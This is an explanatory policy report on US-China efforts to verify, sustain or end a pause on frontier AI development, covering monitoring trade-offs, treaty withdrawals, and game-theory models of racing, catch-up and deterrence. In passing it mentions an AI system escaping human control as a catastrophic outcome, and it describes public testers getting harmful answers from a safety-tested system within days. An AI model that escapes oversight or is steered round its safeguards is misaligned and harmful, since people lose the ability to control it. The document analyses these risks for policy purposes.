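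*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches to verification, based on human oversight, technical proofs and monitored infrastructure. It acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. IFP recommends developing verification technology faster.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At the time of the report, Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Such a system could be useful, but it would depend on each government being willing to report its own problems.

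### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley argues that better technology could make agreement harder, even if it eventually solves the problem of detection. He considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check their records. By combining even a short report on each run with satellite images, job advertisements and data on shipments of parts, an analyst might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments or which data centers are unreliable. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

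A government that fears spying may provide less information, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's politicians may then demand more access, which makes the government more afraid of spying. Better analysis helps monitors catch cheating but also makes the same information more dangerous to share.

The circle is plausible but hasn't been measured, and the missile factory sensor of 1987 is a counterexample. But that sensor only had to recognize a type of missile, which is much simpler than interpreting work that can resemble many kinds of legitimate computing, as an AI monitor must.

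Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give monitors the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, and as little else as possible. Independent experts should test what an adversary could learn from repeated answers combined with other data. The inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this would work for large AI data centers against a hostile state.

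He also wants trusted experts to test claims about cheating under conditions both sides agree on in advance. They would publish their conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep any instructions for cheating secret. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a treaty came close, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

Joint tests of verification methods could begin before governments agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that, so he proposes short rounds of testing that experts could revise as the technology changes.

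Monitors would also have to detect a breach before the training run finished and someone copied the model. Daley wants states to agree beforehand on a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and on consequences that can escalate from closer inspection to lost market access. Even then, a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rivals any warning.

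## How long a ban can last

A ban that works today can still end in at least three ways. Its members may feel less safe and want the weapon back. Technology may make cheating so quick that monitors can't catch it in time. Or the ban may achieve its purpose and no longer be needed.

### When members feel less safe

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, China and Russia never joined, and Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving:

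| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

All five countries cited regional security, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat (Counter-IED Report). Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to make new mines (Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, on March 6, 2025. It gave similar reasons.

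The landmine treaty's exit rule may have encouraged members to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the country is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful.

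The countries that left the treaty were among those with the most to gain from using mines, so the loss is more serious than it looks from the member count. The treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which also borders Russia, but most of them have little need for mines.

Agreements between Washington and Moscow have ended for similar reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. The United States left it in 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states. In 2019 the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build such missiles without limit.

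The New START nuclear treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, and nothing replaced the treaty when it expired in 2026.

In two of these cases, part of the threat came from countries that the treaty did not bind. An AI ban between the United States and China could also end because a third country was catching up, even if both members had complied.

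### When cheating gets faster

A pause in AI development could become harder to maintain even if neither side's intentions changed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their most advanced AI, but their computing power keeps growing.

Suppose the follower secretly starts again. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from what the leader has already done. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slower.

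In a simple version of the model, G is the gap in capability, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

A follower six months behind a leader that has stopped would take 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its lag suggests. This assumes that diffusion initially provides 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

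The full model adds computing power that doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research about once a year, other things equal. The leader's best system stays where it was when the pause began, so a secret program that starts later will catch up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it began in month 24.

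The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own program. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart immediately.

Monitoring has to work within that window. In the example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheater caught in time gets 1, because the other country resumes development too. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheater, and w the length of the window in months. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth

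1 + 2.2e^(−mw).

This is no more than 2.5 if mw is at least 0.383, so if the window is half as long, monitoring has to be twice as intensive.

Each country gains 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
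|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer racing to paying for it.

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep cooperating through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The model no longer applies that late in the pause, because a cheater could not catch up before the leader could restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause.

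If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. An agreement that also required equal amounts of verified safety research from both countries could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to work even at the start.

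These figures are illustrative, since Gan chose the scores and monitoring costs and took the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. The example also assumes that a country suffers a decisive loss as soon as its rival overtakes it. Under the same assumptions about research speed, a leader that waited all 36 months would be overtaken but would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

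The threat to restart can also lose credibility if racing is too dangerous. When Gan used the scenario's estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader initially preferred to let the follower get ahead. Cooperation was then possible only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. The model gives a good reason to expect monitoring to become harder during a pause, but it can't predict how many months negotiators have.

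### Stopping the growth of computing power

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because computing power grows. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the agreement stopped the growth, a secret program in month 24 would have no more computing power than one at the start, so the window would stay at 12 months or slightly more. The cost of enough monitoring would also stay below the gain from cooperating.

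In practice, better training methods could still shorten the window, so governments would have to slow research too, which is harder to monitor.

Limiting the legal supply of AI chips prevents a secret program from growing along with that supply, but it also makes any chips that inspectors miss a larger share of the total. A secret stock of 100,000 H100s would have been about 0.7 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. If the legal total grew a hundredfold, the same stock would be 0.007 percent.

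A freeze would also do far more economic harm than a limit on training, because hospitals and software companies would have to share roughly the chips that already existed, and chip makers would lose most of their business. But inspectors could look for new chip factories, which are much easier to find than a forbidden training run.

### When the purpose is fulfilled

An AI pause could also end because researchers had learned how to build more advanced systems safely. Biologists once ended a pause in a similar way. In 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. But they were a fairly small group, and little money or military power depended on the experiments.

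Treaties offer less guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed major agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty, such as evidence that the danger had passed. Most of their exit terms cover one country wanting to leave before the goal is achieved.

The terms for leaving a treaty vary widely. New START required three months' notice, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Under the naval treaty, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone, as Japan's did at the end of 1936. Several nuclear treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the member decides for itself whether they have.

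A treaty without an exit clause isn't necessarily permanent. Under the general law of treaties, members can end a treaty if they all consent. One member can sometimes leave if circumstances essential to its original consent have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the rise of a new AI power outside the treaty might qualify as such a change.

An AI agreement could end in several ways:

| What ends or loosens the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
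|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone can tell when it arrives | AI may still be dangerous |
| Approval by an expert council | Experts can judge the actual risk | Governments may reject their judgment |
| Passing agreed safety tests | Developers know what to work on | A system may pass and still be dangerous |
| A period without serious AI accidents | Fairly easy to check | Says little about more powerful systems |
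| A joint international AI project | Removes some of the pressure to race | Governments may never agree to create it |

An AI system can pass a safety test and still be unsafe, so these tests are a risky basis for ending a pause, even though they seem objective. Finke describes a system that was attacked by a group of well-rewarded testers, none of whom got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies that want a pause to end will also work hard to satisfy the wording of a test, whether or not their systems are safe.

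If the decision to end the pause depended on the number of accidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. A lack of accidents would also be weak evidence of safety, since the systems most likely to cause a disaster would not exist yet.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organization to oversee its next stage. The organization would spend those years working out the conditions for relaxing the agreement, which would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center.

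This would give governments time to learn before they had to decide what counted as safe. But extending the agreement also requires consent, so a country that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues would instead keep their limits until AI development could continue without the risks that worry them. That avoids a deadline but could turn a pause into a permanent ban.

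### Permanent bans and temporary pauses

A permanent ban has to survive many changes of government, while a pause only has to last until it has served its purpose. If a ban has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the worry that a permanent ban on AI development would probably fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk of a successful secret project would grow until then.

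Some permanent bans have kept their members for a long time, though. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1975. But the Soviet Union violated it for years without leaving, so a treaty's age is poor evidence that its members are complying with it.

A permanent ban gives companies little reason to prepare for a market that will never legally open. Investors would probably put their money elsewhere, and engineers would learn other skills. Governments that expected the ban to collapse would still be tempted to prepare, but they would have fewer people and companies to help them.

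A temporary pause gives companies a legitimate reason to stockpile chips and keep their research teams together, since they expect to restart. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish these companies from ones that do the same because they plan to cheat.

A known end date also weakens penalties as it approaches, because a cheater has fewer years of mutual compliance left to lose. If mutual compliance is worth 2 points a year more than racing, a country caught with ten years left loses up to 20 points, but with one year left it loses only 2. However, a late start also leaves less time to gain an advantage. If a secret program needs six months to overtake the leader, starting it three months before the legal restart achieves much less. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly a cheater can advance.

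If a ban ends when the technology meets a safety standard, it doesn't need a fixed final year. Countries that want the ban to end then have an incentive to fund safety research, but also to lower the standard.

The most detailed plan for a temporary pause is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The nonprofit, which also published the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026 as a recommendation called Plan A (Axios' *First look* (2026)). In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. From about 2030 they hold back better AI methods but keep building data centers, so their systems improve mainly through more computing power. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040.

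### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

The main objection to Plan A is that it stores up progress that someone could release all at once. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI until they far surpass people. Under Plan A, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

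Companies would also publish their new methods, and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once.

Plan A tries to deter this by making each country's data centers easy for its rival to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept authorizing them.

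Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could attack the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The attack might also come too late, because the Americans could already have copied their most advanced system elsewhere. A president who hesitated for a few days might miss the only chance to respond. This threat is less credible than the ozone treaty's trade ban, which members could have imposed with little harm to themselves.

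Plan A would also make the United States and China more equal. In the scenario, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040, and both can read the same research. Gan's model suggests that this would leave each country less time to respond to a breakout.

The importance of the stored progress depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a pause. If that race would almost certainly have killed everyone, making a later race faster adds little danger. If the chance was only 10 percent, a pause that collapsed could leave the world much worse off than no pause.

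Sudden jumps after a pause are hard to find in the history of technology. One possible example is the land speed record, which barely moved for more than a decade after 1947. Drivers then began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, and the record rose from about 400 to 600 miles per hour between 1963 and 1965. A typical ban would also reduce spending on whatever the banned product needs, so less progress would build up during the ban. This applies less to Plan A, which deliberately keeps building data centers.

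The alternative is to stop adding computing power and let methods improve slowly. Forethought leans toward starting this way, partly because governments could allow more chips later, but it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy expensive data centers. However, better methods can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Larger models may also be safer at a given level of ability because they can reason in text that people can read, which more efficient designs may not do.

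One contributor to *AI 2040* also prefers to restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. In the same discussion, a co-author of the scenario accepted that a much longer halt to AI development might be better than Plan A.

Even a pause that lasts its full term may not keep people safe afterward. In Gan's illustrative model, a 24-month pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can prevent a disaster in the other country. The chance is 79 percent if the slower country continues with weaker safety research.

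## Whether rival states must race to build advanced AI

Many people think governments will never agree to pause the development of advanced AI. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a large and lasting advantage over its rivals, that each state values this advantage more than it fears the added danger of hurrying, and that no state can be sure its rivals have stopped. They conclude that states will race even if all of them would be better off not racing.

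The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued along these lines against the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The institute warned that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that binds both countries.

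### Would the winner's lead last?

The best reason to expect a decisive advantage is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose state A is three months ahead of state B when its AI systems start to make research ten times faster. By the time B reaches the same point, A has made as much progress as it would previously have made in 30 months. If A could turn that progress into weapons and cyberattacks quickly enough, it might disarm B before B caught up.

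A might not manage this in three months. It would have to build factories and equipment as well as design them, and B might have nuclear missiles on submarines that A couldn't find. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb, although it had few bombs at first. Leads in AI have also been short. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models in early 2025 suggested that others can quickly learn to do what the leader has done.

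However, a government may race without being certain what winning would bring. If officials think there is a 20 percent chance that losing would mean permanent defeat, they may consider that reason enough.

### Is the prize worth the danger?

An AI system that escapes human control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals. The second premise therefore holds only if governments think such an escape is unlikely or care more about being overtaken.

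*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that rival states care more about being overtaken than about safety. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If both states have a capability of 10 and the multiple is 0.5, each scores 5. If one slows down to improve safety and reaches only 8, its score falls to 3. In the model, both states therefore cut precautions to a minimum.

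The formula has no term for catastrophe, so a government that followed it would race even if racing were certain to kill everyone. The paper justifies this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas loss of control lies in the future. Some officials may well think this way, but the model can't show that they must, because it assumes that they do.

### Racing with safety shortcuts

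*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early and influential model that includes the possibility of catastrophe. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the fastest team wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of precautions.

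Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. Each team scores 1 for its own safe win and 0 for a disaster. They are such bitter enemies that a safe win by the other side also scores 0. If the leader chose precautions of 0.8, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.5, which would give it nearly a 50 percent chance of a safe win and nothing to lose. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions to 0.3, where the follower can't overtake it even by taking none. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

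Less hostility makes the race safer. If a safe win by the other team were worth 0.5 to the loser, the leader could raise its precautions to 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own precautions below 0.3. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.3, while losing would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent. A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous, and two bitter enemies with equal capability would take no precautions.

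Knowing more about a rival's progress can also increase the danger, because teams that know they are close to their rivals take fewer safety precautions. Openness may therefore fail to calm a race.

The model gives good reason to fear that competition erodes safety, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail, because its teams can choose only how carefully to build the system and can't agree to stop. It also assumes that bitter enemies see losing to each other as no better than a disaster that kills everyone.

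### Why the race might be a trust game

Katzke and Futerman, who think the race is a trust game, argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, a rival that was falling behind would have a strong reason to attack first. A system that powerful would also be very dangerous if its owner lost control of it. The race therefore becomes more dangerous as the prize grows, and governments that understood this would prefer that nobody raced.

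This argument is persuasive as long as the dangers grow with the prize. But a government would still want to race if it believed that the prize was huge, that its rival wouldn't dare attack, and that its own engineers could control whatever they built.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether rival states must race depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) is one of the best-known arguments for racing, also has a stake in the debate, since he later founded an investment fund that bets on AI.

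In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A pause brings no risk of catastrophe, while a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far one state is ahead |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1 |
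| Cost of losing control (C) | How bad a catastrophe is for both states, if a safe win is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | How much the outcome depends on things other than capability and speed |

The 15 percent is a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey questions were about advanced AI in general, so the answers don't measure how much danger a race would add.

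### Where the best choice switches

Let p be state A's chance of winning. Let a and b be the chances that a system built by A or B stays under control, which are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses. A's expected score is

p[a − (1 − a)C] + (1 − p)[b(1 − W) − (1 − b)C].

The first part covers cases where A wins, and the second covers cases where B wins. If both states make the same choice, p is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only A races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ).

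Take two equally capable states (Δ = 0) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with σ = 0.1. A state that races alone improves its odds by a factor of about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C = 1, it scores 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. If both pause, each scores 0.5. A's scores for three values of C are:

| | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
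| Only A races | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| Only B races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |

With C = 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With C = 2, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races, as in a trust game. With C = 10, A should pause even if B races, because racing would add too much to the risk B has already created.

The first switch comes at C = 1.59 and the second at C = 8.86. Roussel and colleagues call the situation below the first switch "Preemption", between the two "Trust", and above the second "Safe Harmony".

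Whether C is above 1.59 depends on how a government compares catastrophe with defeat. In a winner-takes-all contest, losing to the rival without a catastrophe scores 0. A leader who thought domination by the rival was as bad as extinction would have a C of 0 and would race. A leader who thought extinction was far worse could easily have a C of 5 or more.

The switch points move a lot when the other assumptions change:

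| Assumption | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 (W = 0.7) | C above 0.81 | C above 5.91 |
| Twice as much uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5 percent risk | C above 2.93 | C above 5.16 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Greater uncertainty does too, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A lower risk from racing makes racing alone more attractive, but in this model a state that takes fewer risks also gains less speed, so its rival loses less by pausing.

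### How sure each side has to be

The third premise, that neither state can be sure the other has stopped, has strong support. The evidence on monitoring suggests that outsiders can't rule out a hidden data center with tens of thousands of chips. But a state may not need certainty to pause. In the example above, when C = 2, A should pause if it is at least 79 percent confident that B will. When C = 5, 20 percent is enough, because a mutual race is then much worse than a mutual pause.

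The value of monitoring therefore depends on what governments already believe about the danger. If C is below 1.59, proof that B has stopped won't persuade A to stop, although a penalty might. If C is between 1.59 and about 3, A needs fairly good evidence. If C is higher, even weak evidence may be enough.

### A leader and a follower

The United States and China are not equally capable, since the United States has far more computing power. Suppose A's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and C is 2. If A pauses, racing raises B's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected score from 0.12 to 0.21, so B races. Even when B races, A does better by pausing, since its expected score is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races.

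Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", because the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution. If C rises above about 3.6, B prefers to pause too. Since A pauses whatever B does, a mutual pause is then the only equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on trust. A large lead can therefore make a pause harder or easier to achieve, depending on how much the follower fears a catastrophe.

The model leaves out several things that would make a pause less attractive. Each state chooses only once, so a follower can't use the pause to catch up as it does in Gan's model. The model also assumes, optimistically, that a pause removes all danger. A mutual pause scores 0.5 because it ends with one of the two states building superintelligence safely, but under a permanent ban neither state would build it. If each state valued such a ban at only 0.3, C would have to exceed 3.2, instead of 1.59, before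 either of two equal rivals preferred keeping the ban to racing alone.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little room for a pause, but they think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite public letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. It shows growing concern among researchers and the public much more clearly than a lasting change in government policy.

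### The case that everyone must accelerate

Dasdan reaches a gloomier conclusion. He describes a type of problem with five features:

- Several independent actors make their own choices.
- Each can hold back or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
- Pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all held back.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

In a single round of this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for every actor to accelerate. Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly fits this description. An actor may gain a decisive lead if it accelerates while others hold back, and may become irrelevant if it holds back while others accelerate.

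A November 2026 revision made the claim more modest. Dasdan now derives the single equilibrium from just two of the features, that pushing ahead is always advantageous and that everyone would gain from universal restraint. He says he hasn't established either for AI in general.

The proof is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal rivals, racing is always the better choice only if C is below 1.59. The two features are also hard to combine. Dasdan argues that even the likely winner would gain from universal restraint, relying heavily on the danger of a catastrophe that would harm winners and losers alike. But the greater that danger, the less a state gains by racing alone.

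Dasdan answers that leaders may ignore or discount the danger. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, such as the number of substitutes and the difficulty of verification, and judges AI harder to control on most of them. Two of his reasons are that military and commercial competition reinforce each other, and that leading in AI brings prestige, unlike poison gas, which brings disgrace. These are sensible reasons for pessimism, though the ratings are his own judgments.

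Dasdan's main example is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and one forecast for 2025 was more than 4.5 million. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or limited range, so both sides are developing drones that can find their own way to a target. The war illustrates how quickly rivals can match each other, but Dasdan acknowledges that it doesn't test an agreement, because the two countries had none on drones. They were also already at war.

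### Why the models disagree

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves catastrophe out of each state's calculation, and Armstrong and colleagues make it no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse. A RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon gives either answer depending on its inputs. According to Dasdan, it is a prisoner's dilemma for some values and a trust game for others.

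Roussel and colleagues assume that a loss of control harms both states equally, whichever one caused it. This shared danger gives both states a reason to want a ban, but it also makes each less willing to pause while its rival races, because the rival's accident could destroy it anyway. If a catastrophe harmed only the state that built the system, the second switch point in the example with equal rivals would fall from 8.86 to about 3.2.

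Trust is harder with more players. Suppose each rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping a pause. A state with one rival can be 90 percent confident that nobody else is racing, but with nine rivals it can be only 39 percent confident. Roussel and colleagues consider two players a fair simplification because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Dasdan also counts companies, universities and open-source developers. Assuming two or three players is probably closer to the truth for the largest training runs, as long as governments can control their own companies. That assumption is much less realistic for work that a small group can do with a published model.

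Governments can hold different beliefs about the danger, and one optimist may be enough to start a race. If A puts C at 3 and B puts it at 1, B will race whatever A does, and A will then race too, even though it would have kept a mutual pause. Dasdan gives a similar example in which only one of two players always prefers to push ahead, yet the only equilibrium is for both to do so. Persuading one government of the danger therefore achieves little unless the other is also persuaded.

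Information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. In a trust game, evidence that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, learning that a rival is close behind makes the leader more reckless. Filtered inspections of the kind Daley proposes could show that a rival has stopped without revealing much about how close it is.

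None of these models shows that states must race. Their results depend on what governments believe, and the best public evidence of those beliefs is what governments have said and done.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China took different public positions on AI in 2025. At a summit in Paris in February, China signed a declaration on AI that the United States declined to sign. In July the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI, but China did not offer to stop making its own systems more capable.

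The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The chance to gain this insight gives the United States a reason to talk, but it also gives China a reason to reveal little.

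In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States and China to slow AI development together. Both governments rejected the idea (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". People in China also saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead, which is how the Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan.

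Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The dialogue therefore isn't specifically about systems that surpass people.

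Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reason is close to the second premise of the argument for racing. Guo said that China wanted to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США через межправительственный диалог по ИИ*, 2026).

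By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models. Less than a week after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

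On November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. Reports differ on what he opposed. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The second version would leave more room for strict American rules.

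Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In his speech to the wider group, Xi encouraged countries to use AI to upgrade their industries.

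The next day Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect Trump and Xi's agreement to keep people in charge of major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

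So far the two governments have accepted only measures that lose them little even if the other side doesn't cooperate. Reporting an accident or comparing safety tests doesn't require either to give up any chips or training runs. If they mean what they say about AI's benefits, both probably consider the harm from losing control too small for a mutual pause to appeal to them.

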